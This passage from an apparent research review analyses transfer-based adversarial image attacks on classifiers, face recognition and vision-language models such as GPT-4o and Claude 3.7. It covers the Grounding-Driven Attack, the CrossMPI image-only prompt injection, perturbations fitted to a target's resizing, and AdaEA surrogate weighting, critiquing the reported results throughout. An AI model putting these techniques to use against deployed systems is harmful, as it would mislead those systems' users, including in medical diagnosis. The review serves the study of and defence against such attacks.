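Song and Jung also ran a test closer to the question here, using an importance mask taken from the surrogate. They used the attack by He and colleagues, which trains a network to generate sparse perturbations. Confining the perturbations to regions important to ResNet-50 raised the mean ASR on the other convolutional networks from 25.2 to 29.2 percent. Song and Jung then improved the training with a rule that adjusts how strongly it favours sparsity after every pass through the data, to keep the share of altered pixels near 10 percent. With this rule, the attack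 reached 40.8 percent without the mask but only 29.5 percent with it.

The analysis attributes the loss to the regions that the mask excludes, because the better training had improved the perturbation only in those regions. A map that steers the perturbation without forbidding any location, like the one in *Don't Waste the Noise*, might avoid part of this loss. It would still shift the perturbation away from pixels that matter little to the surrogate but may matter to the target.

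The ten classifiers would be difficult transfer targets in any case. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that the best transfer attack on the strongest defended classifier succeeded only 12.5 percent of the time, even with a robust model among the surrogates. It also found that the gradients of robust targets align better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even across very different architectures. Since the importance map is made from gradients, an attacker facing a robust target would do better to compute it on a robust surrogate.

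A transfer test could reuse the existing controls by making perturbations on a surrogate model with no map, a shuffled map, a blurred map and the full map, then trying each on unseen models. Perturbations made with the blurred map may transfer best, since classifiers are more likely to agree on which areas of an image matter than on which pixels do.

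## Moving the budget to described objects: the Grounding-Driven Attack

The blurred map in *Don't Waste the Noise* suggested that a rough map of the important areas might be enough, and a caption can supply one. In *Understanding and Enhancing Encoder-based Adversarial Transferability against Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to attack vision-language models that the attacker can't inspect or query. They call the method the Grounding-Driven Attack (GDA), after "grounding", the field's word for linking a phrase to the part of an image it describes.

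In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers, a small network converts these lists into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. GDA computes its gradients on an encoder alone, normally a version of CLIP, which takes far less computation than computing them through a whole vision-language model.

Earlier attacks of this kind transfer poorly. VT-Attack, the strongest that Zhang and colleagues tested, made OpenFlamingo, which uses the same encoder as the surrogate, misdescribe 99.8 percent of images. The rate fell to 46.0 percent on LLaVA, which uses that encoder with a different language model, and to 11.0 percent on the commercial model GPT-4o.

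### Encoders disagree about which patches matter

Part of the reason is that the patches that matter most to one encoder often matter little to another. Zhang and colleagues took the top 20 percent of patches for each encoder and measured the overlap between encoders, meaning the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. It ranged from about 0.10 to 0.22. On a 16 by 16 grid, the top 20 percent is 51 patches, so two encoders with an overlap of 0.22 share about 18. Two random sets would share about 10, an overlap of 0.11, so the least similar encoders agreed no better than chance.

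Even when an attack uses the target model's own encoder, it can change the patches most important to that encoder and still miss the ones that shape the answer. When LLaVA describes an image, for example, its language model draws on different regions from those its encoder emphasises.

The second obstacle is redundancy. Zhang and colleagues covered most of a dog in a photograph, and LLaVA still recognised it. A leg or an ear can be enough to identify the dog, so an attack that changes only some of its patches leaves plenty of evidence.

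The Grounding-Driven Attack addresses both problems by perturbing everything in the image that a caption describes. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions, so the patches that match a caption should also matter to other models that describe images. This is a reasonable guess, but the map of these patches comes from a single encoder and may carry some of its peculiarities.

### Setting the caps from a caption

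GDA builds its allocation map in three steps:

1. A vision-language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, describes the image in one short sentence.
2. The surrogate measures how well the image matches the sentence. A method called Grad-ECLIP then estimates how much each patch contributes to the match, by combining the attention the patch receives with the effect of its content on the match score.
3. The attack enlarges the patch scores into a map M with a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel, and uses the map to set that pixel's cap.

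The formula for the caps reduces to

capᵢ = ε · [r + (1 − r) · Mᵢ / M̄],

where M̄ is the average of the map and r is the base share, the part of the budget that every pixel receives regardless of the map. At r = 1 all caps are equal. At r = 0 a pixel that has nothing to do with the caption can't change at all. The stated default is r = 0.2.

In this formula ε is the average cap, so the cap on some pixels can be higher. With ε = 8/255 and r = 0.2, every pixel gets 1.6/255, and the attack distributes the remaining 6.4/255 per pixel in proportion to the map. Suppose the map covers a fifth of the image evenly and is zero elsewhere. Each pixel in that fifth receives another 5 × 6.4/255 = 32/255, which raises its cap to 33.6/255, while the cap on the other pixels stays at 1.6/255. The average is still (0.2 × 33.6 + 0.8 × 1.6)/255 = 8/255.

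The mean hides how different this perturbation is. If the attack uses every allowance, the root-mean-square change is

√(0.2 × 33.6² + 0.8 × 1.6²) ≈ 15,

against 8 for a uniform attack, both out of 255. So the Euclidean length almost doubles, and the peak more than quadruples, with the same total change. Real maps fade gradually from object to background, so the actual caps vary more smoothly than in this example.

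### Did the other attacks have the same freedom?

Zhang and colleagues describe all the perturbations as bounded by a peak limit of 8/255. This is true of the other attacks, but GDA can exceed 8/255 in some places, so the comparison favours GDA under a peak limit. The comparison is fairer under a total budget, since every attack's caps add up to the same sum, but the other attacks still couldn't concentrate their changes because they had a uniform cap and no map.

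A test on LLaVA with larger budgets helps show how much this matters. Most of the other attacks reached only 40 to 50 percent at a uniform 16/255, which allows twice the total change of GDA's average cap of 8/255. GDA reached 55.4 percent, so its higher peak alone can't explain its lead over them. Zhang and colleagues name two attacks in this group, but neither is VT-Attack, the strongest rival, which had already reached 46.0 percent at 8/255.

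### The three-part loss

GDA takes 100 gradient-sign steps of 1/255 and clips each pixel to its cap. The caps determine where the perturbation may be large, and the loss determines what it should do there. The attack tries to increase the sum of three distances, all measured in the surrogate:

- the distance between the perturbed image and the caption;
- the distance between the perturbed and the original image, computed over all patches and one summary of the whole image;
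- for each noun phrase in the caption, the distance between the perturbed patches that match the phrase and the average of the same patches in the original image.

The third distance addresses redundancy. If the caption is "A brown dog jumps over a log", the attack finds the patches that match "a brown dog" and those that match "a log" and pushes each one away from its original meaning. Badly distorting a few patches is therefore not enough to score well. Adding verbs to the noun phrases lowered the success rate on LLaVA from 55.4 to 54.3 percent. A verb usually has no region of its own in the image beyond the objects involved.

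The attack doesn't need a good caption, only the names of the main objects. When a smaller open model, BLIP-2, wrote the captions instead of GPT-4o, the success rate on LLaVA fell only from 55.4 to 55.3 percent. A caption that left out the main objects or got them wrong would presumably lower it more.

### Results by task

Most of the tests used CLIP ViT-L/14 as the only surrogate. In the captioning test, each target model described photographs in one sentence. The table compares GDA with VT-Attack, the best of the other attacks on these targets. It leaves out an attack computed directly on BLIP-2, which did much better on that model.

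| Captioning target | VT-Attack | GDA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 46.0% | 55.4% | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.4% | 39.0% | 7.6 |
| InternVL3 | 31.6% | 41.2% | 9.6 |
| BLIP-2 | 27.6% | 38.6% | 11.0 |
| Kimi-VL | 28.2% | 33.2% | 5.0 |
| OpenFlamingo | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 16.6% | 5.6 |

With several surrogates, GDA had a success rate of 81.7 percent on GPT-5.4, a newer commercial model, compared with 63.7 percent for the best rival. These rates aren't comparable with those on GPT-4o, because using several surrogates usually improves transfer for any attack. The 18-point gap is still the largest on a commercial model.

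The gains were much smaller on the other two tasks. In image classification, where the models assigned CIFAR-10 images to one of ten classes, the average success rate over eight models rose from 57.4 percent for VT-Attack to 60.7 percent for GDA. However, averaging the individual models' rates gives 57.9 percent for VT-Attack, which makes the gain 2.8 points instead of 3.3.

On a dataset of questions about text in images, the published averages are 62.6 percent for the best rival and 64.5 percent for GDA. These don't match the individual rates either. Averaging those rates gives 64.0 percent for GDA and 62.4 percent for the best rival, which is then a different attack, Attack-Bard. The 1.6-point gain is too small to rely on, and the two attacks tied on Gemini 2.0.

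The models already got 17.5 percent of the classification images and about 42 percent of the questions wrong without any perturbation. On the questions, GDA added about 22 percentage points to the error rate and Attack-Bard about 20. OpenFlamingo and BLIP-2 already failed on about 90 percent of the questions, which left little room to measure an attack's strength.

The map probably also suits captioning better than question answering. If someone asks which brand of beer a man in a photograph is holding, the answer depends on a few letters on the label. A caption would mention the man and the bottle, so GDA would spread its budget over both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that perturbing the regions relevant to a task could work better. In CIFAR-10 images the object often fills much of the frame, so there is less background to take budget from.

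They also attacked GPT-4.1 with 100 chest X-rays, divided evenly between healthy lungs, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity, and report that it misdiagnosed 61 percent. That figure is hard to interpret because they give no error rate for the unaltered X-rays, and a model guessing at random among four categories would be wrong 75 percent of the time.

### A model decides what counts as a wrong caption

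A photograph has many acceptable captions, so a caption cannot be checked against a single correct label as a classifier's answer can. Zhang and colleagues therefore used GPT-4.1 as a judge. They gave it the original image and the target model's description of the perturbed one, and asked whether the description could reasonably apply to the original, even if it left out objects or details. The attack success rate is the share of descriptions for which GPT-4.1 answered "No".

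This standard is lenient. For a photograph of a dog catching a frisbee, "a dog on a lawn" would pass and "a cat on a sofa" would fail, so an attack that only made descriptions vaguer would get little credit. The judge never received the perturbed image, so the perturbation couldn't affect it directly.

To test whether the choice of judge affected the results, they had four models judge the same 100 sets of LLaVA captions. Pairs of judges agreed on 84 to 98 of the sets, about 90 on average, and all four agreed on 82. Agreement was highest between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, both from OpenAI, and lowest between two versions of Gemini.

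Zhang and colleagues say that this measures consistency among judges, not accuracy against human opinion. A disagreement of 10 percent is as large as most of GDA's gains, but it would distort a comparison between two attacks only if the judges favoured one of them. A larger concern is that the captioning results don't show how many of LLaVA's captions for unaltered images the judge would reject, since some of those must be wrong too.

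CLIP provides a second measure, without a judge, by scoring how well a description matches the original image. A lower score means a stronger attack. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction (2026)* uses a drop in this similarity as its criterion for success. Averaged over five CLIP models, the similarity for LLaVA's descriptions was 0.315 on unaltered images, 0.303 after VT-Attack and 0.297 after GDA. For GPT-4o the figures were 0.332, 0.328 and 0.325. This measure ranks the attacks in the same order as the judge does, but one of the five CLIP models is the surrogate itself.

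### How much comes from the caps and how much from the loss

Zhang and colleagues added the attack's parts one at a time and tested each version on three models. In the versions without the map, every pixel can change by up to 8/255.

| Version | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the original image only | 39.0% | 25.0% | 23.5% |
| Distance from the caption added | 44.2% | 30.0% | 28.7% |
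| Noun phrases added | 48.8% | 31.2% | 35.4% |
| Caps from the map added (full attack) | 55.4% | 39.0% | 41.2% |
| VT-Attack, for comparison | 46.0% | 31.4% | 31.6% |

The first version is designed much like Attack-Bard, which pushes the perturbed image away from the original in the same way. Its success rates are within a percentage point of Attack-Bard's on all three models, which suggests that the results for the rival attacks are sound.

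Without the map, the new loss beat VT-Attack by an average of only 2.1 points, and it did no better than VT-Attack on Qwen2.5-VL. Adding the map gained another 6.6, 7.8 and 5.8 points, an average of 6.7. About three quarters of GDA's lead over VT-Attack on these models therefore comes from the map.

The evidence for the allocation is also more consistent than the evidence for the noun phrases. Adding the noun phrases to the loss led the judge to reject more of LLaVA's captions, but it also raised the CLIP similarity between caption and image from 0.303 to 0.306, which suggests a weaker attack. Adding the map strengthened the attack by both measures on all three models.

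The sweep over the base share shows how strongly the budget should follow the map. The table uses the earlier example, in which the map covers a fifth of the image, to show what each setting allows. The last column averages the success rates on LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.

| Base share r | Cap on the object (/255) | Cap elsewhere (/255) | Root-mean-square change (/255) | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
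| 1.0 (uniform) | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 38.5% |
| 0.8 | 14.4 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 41.3% |
| 0.6 | 20.8 | 4.8 | 10.2 | 42.1% |
| 0.4 | 27.2 | 3.2 | 12.5 | 45.2% |
| 0.2 | 33.6 | 1.6 | 15.1 | 45.1% |

The success rates in the main results are for r = 0.4, not the stated default of 0.2. The two settings perform almost equally well, but the headline rates probably come from a somewhat less extreme allocation than the default implies.

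The ablation compares the map only with a uniform cap, so it can't separate the effect of choosing where to perturb from the effect of a larger Euclidean change. The sweep over r hints that the size of the change doesn't explain the whole gain. At r = 0.8, the root-mean-square change in the example grows by only 8 percent, yet the attack already achieves more than 40 percent of its gain. Between r = 0.4 and r = 0.2, the change grows by another fifth, but the success rate doesn't improve.

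A shuffled map, as in *Don't Waste the Noise*, would be a better test, because part of the 6.7 points may come from making the budget uneven, regardless of which regions get more of it.

The advantage also depends on the surrogate. When Zhang and colleagues replaced CLIP ViT-L/14 with other encoders, GDA still led VT-Attack on LLaVA, by 8.2 points with a smaller CLIP model and 5.8 points with SigLIP, another encoder trained on images and text. With DINOv2, which learns from images alone, the lead shrank to 0.4 points and both attacks succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. GDA's perturbations also followed the caption map more closely than VT-Attack's. The overlap between the most heavily perturbed fifth of patches and the most relevant fifth was 0.29 for GDA and 0.13 for VT-Attack. Since the same method produced both the caps and the measurement, this overlap confirms that the attack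 works as designed, but not that other models rely on those patches.

### Mixed image-quality scores

Zhang and colleagues compared GDA with seven other attacks on six perceptual metrics, and GDA scored no worse than the others, even though a perturbation of up to 33.6/255 on the main object ought to be visible. Higher scores are better on every metric except LPIPS.

| Metric | VT-Attack | Best of the seven rivals | GDA | GDA's rank among the eight |
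|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.898 | 0.909 | 0.916 | 1 |
| LPIPS | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 1 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.9836 | 0.9856 | 0.9857 | 1 |
| FSIM | 0.799 | 0.832 | 0.810 | 2 |
| VIF | 0.644 | 0.685 | 0.678 | 2 |
| HaarPSI | 0.939 | 0.945 | 0.934 | 7 |

GDA ranks first on three of the six image-quality metrics, though its lead on MS-SSIM is negligible, and second-to-last on HaarPSI. Zhang and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that GDA is best on most metrics. The attack that beats GDA on FSIM and VIF is one of the weakest, fooling LLaVA only 17.6 percent of the time, so we would expect its images to be cleaner. GDA beats VT-Attack on five of the six metrics.

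These averages reveal little about how the object looks. SSIM is averaged over the whole image, so an attack can score well by leaving most of the picture alone. Suppose the image is perfectly flat and the noise uses the full allowance. By the simplified SSIM formula given earlier, a uniform change of ±8 scores 0.48 everywhere. With GDA's caps in the example, the background scores 0.96 and the object 0.05. The average rises to 0.78, although the object, a fifth of the image, is far more distorted. Since people usually look at the object, only a test with viewers could establish whether GDA's perturbations are as hard to see as the metrics suggest.

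### CrossMPI: the same idea with a different result

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also tested uneven caps on vision-language models, in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*. Their targeted attack, CrossMPI, has an average cap of 16/255. One mask they tested is the saliency mask from SGMA, Zhang and colleagues' earlier version of GDA. Their own mask combines the caption map with distance from the map's centre, so the caps fall off gradually around the main object.

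A setting λ controls how much of the budget the mask redistributes. It corresponds to 1 − r in GDA, where r is the base share. The cap is uniform at λ = 0, and the caps follow the mask entirely at λ = 1. Yang and colleagues computed the perturbations on one version of the open model MiniGPT-4 and tested them on four other models. The table gives the average success rate on those four.

| Budget mask | Mean ASR on the four other models |
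|---|---|
| Uniform cap (λ = 0) | 90.0% |
| λ = 0.1 | 88.8% |
| λ = 0.2 | 89.3% |
| λ = 0.3 | 92.0% |
| λ = 0.4 | 88.2% |
| λ = 0.5 | 88.0% |
| λ = 0.6 | 88.8% |
| λ = 0.7 | 91.2% |
| λ = 0.8 | 87.8% |
| λ = 0.9 | 86.8% |
| λ = 1.0 | 86.0% |
| Saliency mask from SGMA | 87.7% |

Yang and colleagues chose λ = 0.3 and conclude that a moderate redistribution transfers best, but their results give little support for this. Only two of the ten settings beat the uniform cap, and they aren't next to each other. If moderate redistribution helped, 0.2 and 0.4 should also have done well, but both did worse than no mask.

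The lead of 2 points at λ = 0.3 is also within the noise. In another ablation, what appears to be the same attack without a mask averaged 91.4 percent instead of 90.0, which would cut the lead to 0.6. Yang and colleagues report using 500 images per dataset, but rates such as 83.33 percent can't come from 500 images. Most of the rates fit a sample of 102, where one image moves a model's rate by about a point. They also picked the best λ from the same results they report, so that value probably benefited from luck.

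The clearer finding is that strong redistribution didn't help. The mask from SGMA scored 2.3 points below the uniform cap, and full redistribution scored 4 points below it. Both differences are small for samples of this size, but neither is evidence of a gain like the 6.7 points in GDA's ablation.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. CrossMPI already succeeded about 90 percent of the time with a uniform cap, so a better mask could add little. On Qwen2.5-VL, the same surrogate gave a success rate of only 7.8 percent in one of the main tests, but the mask ablation didn't include that model. CrossMPI's average cap is also twice GDA's, which may make it matter less where the change goes.

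The attacks also have different goals. GDA only has to make a model misdescribe what is already in the picture, while CrossMPI has to make it give an answer the attacker chose. That answer may refer to something that isn't in the picture, like the marmoset in the everywhere attack, so concentrating the budget on the described object may take it away from places where the change would have worked.

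## Fitting the perturbation to the target's image processing

An allocation map sets where in an image the perturbation goes, but a vision-language model rarely processes the image exactly as the attacker saved it. The model first resizes the image, may pad or crop it, and then cuts it into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide. These steps can weaken or remove a perturbation. An attacker who knows them can account for them when computing the perturbation, which favors changes that survive and needs no larger budget.

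### How resizing removes a change

Suppose a model halves an image's width and height by averaging each 2×2 block into one pixel. If the perturbation alternates between +8 and −8 like a chessboard, the changes in each block average to zero. The model then receives the same resized image as it would without the attack, even though the attacker changed every pixel by the full peak limit. Nearest-neighbour resizing instead keeps one pixel from each block. The table compares the two methods, assuming that nearest-neighbour keeps the top-left pixel.

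| Pattern | Top row of block | Bottom row of block | After averaging | After nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | +8, +8 | +8, +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Chessboard | +8, −8 | −8, +8 | 0 | +8 |
| Corner left out | 0, +8 | +8, +8 | +6 | 0 |

The chessboard reaches only a model that uses nearest-neighbour resizing, and the pattern with the corner left out reaches only one that resizes by averaging. Two models with identical networks could therefore produce different outputs for the same image.

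Padding and cropping matter because they shift the blocks. For example, a perturbation might consist of vertical stripes two pixels wide that alternate between +8 and −8. If every block lies inside one stripe, averaging leaves the perturbation at full strength. If the model first adds a single column of pixels on the left, every block straddles two stripes and they cancel out.

An attack that computes its gradients through the averaging step automatically avoids the chessboard pattern. The four pixels in a block have the same effect on the merged pixel, so they get the same gradient and the attack changes them in the same direction.

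Real resizers use more complicated weights. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) proves that the common kind, which stores weights as whole numbers, also maps some changes to exactly zero. For 17 of 20 processing configurations, the researchers constructed two images with different correct answers that reach the model as identical data. They showed that their construction can't work for the other three. They made the changes large and visible to test what models can see. A small perturbation can stop working even if resizing doesn't remove it completely.

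On ordinary classifiers, the attack success accidentally lost to image processing can be small. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested perturbations made on ResNet-50, with a peak limit of 8/255, against a range of popular models. The models classified all the images correctly without an attack. Under attack, their average accuracy was 86.16 percent without preprocessing and 87.79 percent with each model's usual resizing and cropping, so the processing undid about an eighth of the successful attacks.

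The loss is much larger for attacks that query the target and try to keep the Euclidean change small. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, attacked a classifier that shrinks images from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side by nearest-neighbour resizing. One attack needed a mean Euclidean change of 16.5, compared with 3.6 without resizing. This 4.6-fold increase matches the ratio between the two image widths, as we would expect if the attack spreads its change evenly over all the pixels, including the 95 percent that the resizer throws away. When the attack took the resizing into account, the change fell to 3.7.

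A peak limit caps the change to each pixel separately, so perturbing pixels that the target discards doesn't reduce the change allowed in the others. Most transfer attacks use a peak limit, so averaging and shifting pixels weakens them more than discarding pixels does.

### Attacks fitted to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7

Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, showed that an outsider can infer a deployed vision-language model's patch size and input resolution from its answers to ordinary queries. They concluded that GPT-4o resizes every image to 512 by 512 pixels, while Claude 3.7 adjusts its resolution to the image. Outsiders can't check these two conclusions as they could for open models, whose settings are public.

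They then used the results in a targeted attack. It had a peak limit of 8/255, three surrogates and 1,000 steps, and it minimised

loss after the target's processing − 0.5 · loss after the other model's processing.

The first loss makes the attack work after the target's resizing, and subtracting the other loss makes it fail after the other model's resizing. The surrogates still cut the image into patches of their own size, so the inferred patch size doesn't appear to affect the attack.

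The baseline attacked the same surrogates with random crops and flips but did not imitate either model's processing. GPT-4.1 judged the descriptions and counted a success only if a description fitted the attacker's chosen object and not the original one.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with random crops and flips | 78.5% | 13.5% |
| Fitted to GPT-4o, sparing Claude 3.7 | 86.5% | 4.5% |
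| Fitted to Claude 3.7, sparing GPT-4o | 62.5% | 18.5% |

Fitting the attack raised the success rate by 8 points on GPT-4o and 5 points on Claude 3.7. Hu and colleagues report using 1,000 images, but all six rates end in .5, which would be very unlikely with 1,000 images and is consistent with a sample of 200. If the sample was 200, the gain on Claude 3.7 is ten images and could easily be chance, while the gain on GPT-4o is just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

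Hu and colleagues didn't test the attack without the subtracted loss, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing the target's processing. That knowledge probably does account for the gain, because leaving the other model unaffected is an extra goal that would normally make the main one harder to reach. The result may also depend on GPT-4o's detail setting. They used low detail by default, and high detail adds close-up crops of the image.

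The evidence that an attack can spare a model is stronger. Compared with the baseline, success on the spared model fell by 9 points for Claude 3.7 and 16 points for GPT-4o, which is unlikely to be chance even with only 200 images. An attack can therefore make GPT-4o report the chosen object while Claude 3.7 rarely does. The reverse didn't work, since images fitted to Claude 3.7 still fooled GPT-4o more than three times as often as Claude. A spared model may also have described the original object wrongly, because "spared" means only that it didn't report the chosen one.

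Much of the contrast was already present in the baseline, which did 65 points better on GPT-4o. M-Attack, which uses random crops and no knowledge of the target, shows a similar gap. It succeeded on 87 percent of images with GPT-4o and 19 percent with Claude 3.5 at the loosest threshold reported in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025). Differences in processing may explain some of this gap, but the models differ in many other ways.

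### Mismatched processing in face recognition

Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, isolated the effect of processing more cleanly by computing and testing the perturbations on the same recognition network, ArcFace. These attacks can protect privacy by slightly changing a photograph so that a face recognition system no longer matches it to other pictures of the same person. Such a system first detects the face and crops the image to it, then shrinks the crop to the network's input size.

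The study covered three attacks, seven face detectors and four resizing methods, on 3,000 photographs of 300 people. When the attack and the system used the same detector, at least 99 percent of the images escaped recognition. When they used different detectors, the rate fell as low as 22 percent, for instance when the attack LowKey used the Centerface detector and the system used OpenCV's. Other mismatches barely lowered the rate. LowKey images made with the YOLO detector always escaped recognition by a system using RetinaFace, which crops faces in much the same way as YOLO.

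The resizing method hardly mattered. Croft and colleagues measured the network's similarity score between the altered photograph and an original of the same person, which runs from −1 to 1 and is better for the attacker when lower. For LowKey the score stayed between −0.45 and −0.59 whichever resizing methods the attacker and the target used, while a mismatched detector could raise it from −0.58 to 0.56. The one exception, which they don't discuss, was another attack, MIM, with nearest-neighbour resizing. Its score was at least 0.87 against every system, including one with the same resizing. Since matching the resizing didn't help, the attack itself probably failed.

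Even with the right detector, the perturbation may not fit perfectly, because it can also move the crop. When Croft and colleagues ran the detector again on the altered photographs, the new crop overlapped the old one by about 94 percent, and LowKey's score weakened from −0.58 to −0.30. Their main tests kept the original crop, so a real system would probably be harder to fool than in those tests.

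### Random processing without knowledge of the target

Instead of inferring the target's image processing, an attacker could vary the processing at random during the attack, so that the perturbation has to work under many variations. The same face-recognition study comes closest to comparing the two approaches directly. In each step, its attack averaged over nine versions of the image, five with crops from randomly chosen detectors and four with random resizing. The table shows the success rates against a system that uses OpenCV's detector.

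| Attack | Made with a different detector (MTCNN) | Made with random processing | Made with OpenCV's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowKey | 66% | 90% | 100% |
| MIM | 69% | 89% | 100% |
| TIP-IM | 84% | 90% | 100% |

For LowKey and MIM, random processing recovered about two thirds of the loss caused by the mismatch. But it recovered less than a quarter of the difference in LowKey's similarity score, which was 0.39 with the wrong detector, 0.16 with random processing and −0.60 with the right detector. Random processing also needs about nine times as many gradient computations. It used some information about the target too, because the random detectors came from the same software library as the systems under test and probably often included the right one.

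In the test by Hu and colleagues, the baseline's random crops reached 78.5 percent on GPT-4o, and knowledge of the target's image processing added 8 points. Most recent attacks on commercial models don't use that knowledge. For example, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) describes PRAF-Attack, which combines random crops with target images at three resolutions. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested it on twelve models, six of them commercial, and report better transfer than seven earlier attacks.

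The effect of random changes depends on their settings and on the surrogate, however. M-Attack did worse with crops covering 10 to 40 percent of the image than with crops covering at least half. Jiang and Chen (2026) found in *The Scissors Effect* that random resizing and padding raised average transfer success on four ImageNet classifiers from 44.0 to 58.6 percent with an ordinary surrogate, but lowered it from 76.0 to 65.7 percent with an adversarially trained one.

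They tentatively suggest that resizing somewhat distorts every surrogate's gradient, and that only ordinary surrogates have gradients noisy enough for the averaging to make up for this. If so, much of the benefit of random resizing comes from cleaner gradients and has little to do with the target's processing. Random resizing and knowledge of the target would then solve partly different problems, and an attacker could gain from using both.

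### Hiding or varying the processing

Keeping the processing secret offers little protection. Hu and colleagues inferred it for commercial models for an estimated 10 to 50 dollars in query fees, and Sitawarin and colleagues had already done the same for publicly hosted classifiers. The baseline's success on GPT-4o suggests that perfect secrecy would have lowered the attack's success rate there by only about 8 points.

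Varying the processing is more promising, but the evidence is limited. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing the processing at random for each image, and concede that their inference may fail if a model has no single fixed resolution. They didn't test whether random processing would also weaken the attack. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that in earlier work, random defences, including random resizing and padding, were effective against attackers without full access to the model but not against those with it. Sitawarin and colleagues cite findings that a little random noise hinders attacks that rely on queries.

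Transfer attacks are a harder case, because many of them already use random resizing. The face-recognition results are a rough guide. Attacks on a system that switched detectors unpredictably would often be mismatched, and some mismatches cut attack success to 22 percent. But an attacker who also varied the detector would recover part of the loss, as LowKey did when its success rose from 66 to 90 percent.

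Changing the resizing method may not help much either. Cakiroglu and colleagues note that two different images may still reach the model as identical data when a different resizing filter is used. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) found most existing defences for the resizing step ineffective against attacks that exploit that step and the model together.

A defender who tests any of these measures should run the attack both with and without random resizing. Jiang and Chen point out that random resizing weakens the attack when the surrogate is adversarially trained, which makes the defence look better than it is.

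## Choosing and weighting surrogates for an unknown target

An attacker who knows how a model resizes images still doesn't know the network that processes them. Without access to the target's internals or outputs, the attacker can adapt a perturbation to it only by choosing which surrogate models to attack and how much weight to give each.

### Why a plain average can follow one surrogate

Attacks usually combine surrogates by averaging their raw class scores, probabilities or losses (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2023, *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*). The attack then takes ordinary gradient-sign steps on the average. This often works well. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the attack success rate (ASR) on transformers more than doubled when the attack used four surrogates instead of one.

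Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, however. Suppose three surrogates have loss gradients of +0.9, −0.2 and −0.3 at one pixel value. The average is about +0.13, so the attack raises the value, although this lowers the loss on two of the three models. When the attack averages losses, models it has already fooled tend to have more influence, because the gradient of the standard classification loss is close to zero while a model is confident of the correct label and grows once the model begins to err. When the attack averages raw scores, a surrogate whose scores span a wider range has more influence.

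The mix of architectures matters too, because similar networks have similar gradients. In tests on CIFAR-10 by Chen and colleagues, three convolutional surrogates fooled convolutional targets 50.9 percent of the time and transformers only 10.8 percent. Adding one small transformer to the three raised the rate on transformers to 22.5 percent. Three transformers alone fooled transformer targets 69.8 percent of the time and convolutional targets 36.7 percent. All three transformer targets and two of the three convolutional ones were larger versions of surrogates, which inflates the rates within a family but not those across families.

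### AdaEA: weights that change at every step

Chen and colleagues' attack, AdaEA, replaces the equal shares with weights that it recomputes at every step:

1. Compute each surrogate's own gradient at the current image.
2. Make one trial image per surrogate by taking a single step along that surrogate's gradient.
3. Run every trial image through every surrogate. Call the loss of surrogate k on the image made with surrogate i s(k, i).
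4. Score each of the K surrogates by how well its trial image works on the others: ρᵢ = β/(K − 1) · Σ s(k, i)/s(k, k), summed over all k except i.
5. Turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, with wᵢ = exp(ρᵢ) / Σ exp(ρₖ).
6. Combine the raw class scores with these weights, compute the gradient, filter it and take the step.

A ratio of 1 in step 4 means that surrogate i's image works as well against model k as k's own image does. Chen and colleagues set β to 10, so small differences in the average ratio produce large differences in weight. If three surrogates have average ratios of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, their weights are 67, 24 and 9 percent. One surrogate can still dominate, but now because its perturbations work on the others.

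The filter in step 6 handles pixels where the surrogates disagree. At each pixel, a surrogate's gradient consists of three numbers, one per colour. AdaEA computes the cosine between these triples for every pair of surrogates. The cosine is 1 when the two triples point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the average over all pairs is −0.3 or lower, AdaEA sets the gradient at that pixel to zero, so the pixel doesn't change in that step.

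With four surrogates, the lowest possible average is −1/3, so the filter acts only when the surrogates' directions nearly cancel, for instance when two would brighten a pixel and two would darken it. A three-to-one split averages 0 and passes. Without the filter, the sign operation would turn the small remainder left after cancellation into a full step, which may explain why such a narrow rule helps.

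The main tests used a small ResNet, Inception-v3 and two small transformers as surrogates, with a peak limit of 8/255 and 20 steps. The eight targets were four convolutional networks and four transformers.

| Dataset | Mean ASR, plain average | Mean ASR, AdaEA | Gain on convolutional targets | Gain on transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.6% | 45.1% | 11.3 points | 25.8 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.8% | 71.1% | 3.1 points | 11.5 points |
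| ImageNet | 46.4% | 49.4% | 1.0 point | 5.0 points |

AdaEA's 18.5-point gain over plain averaging on CIFAR-10 shrinks to 3 points on ImageNet, the dataset closest to real photographs. The gain also shrinks when the underlying attack is stronger. With random resizing and padding, plain averaging reached 72.4 percent on a similar set of CIFAR-10 targets, and AdaEA reached 80.3 percent.

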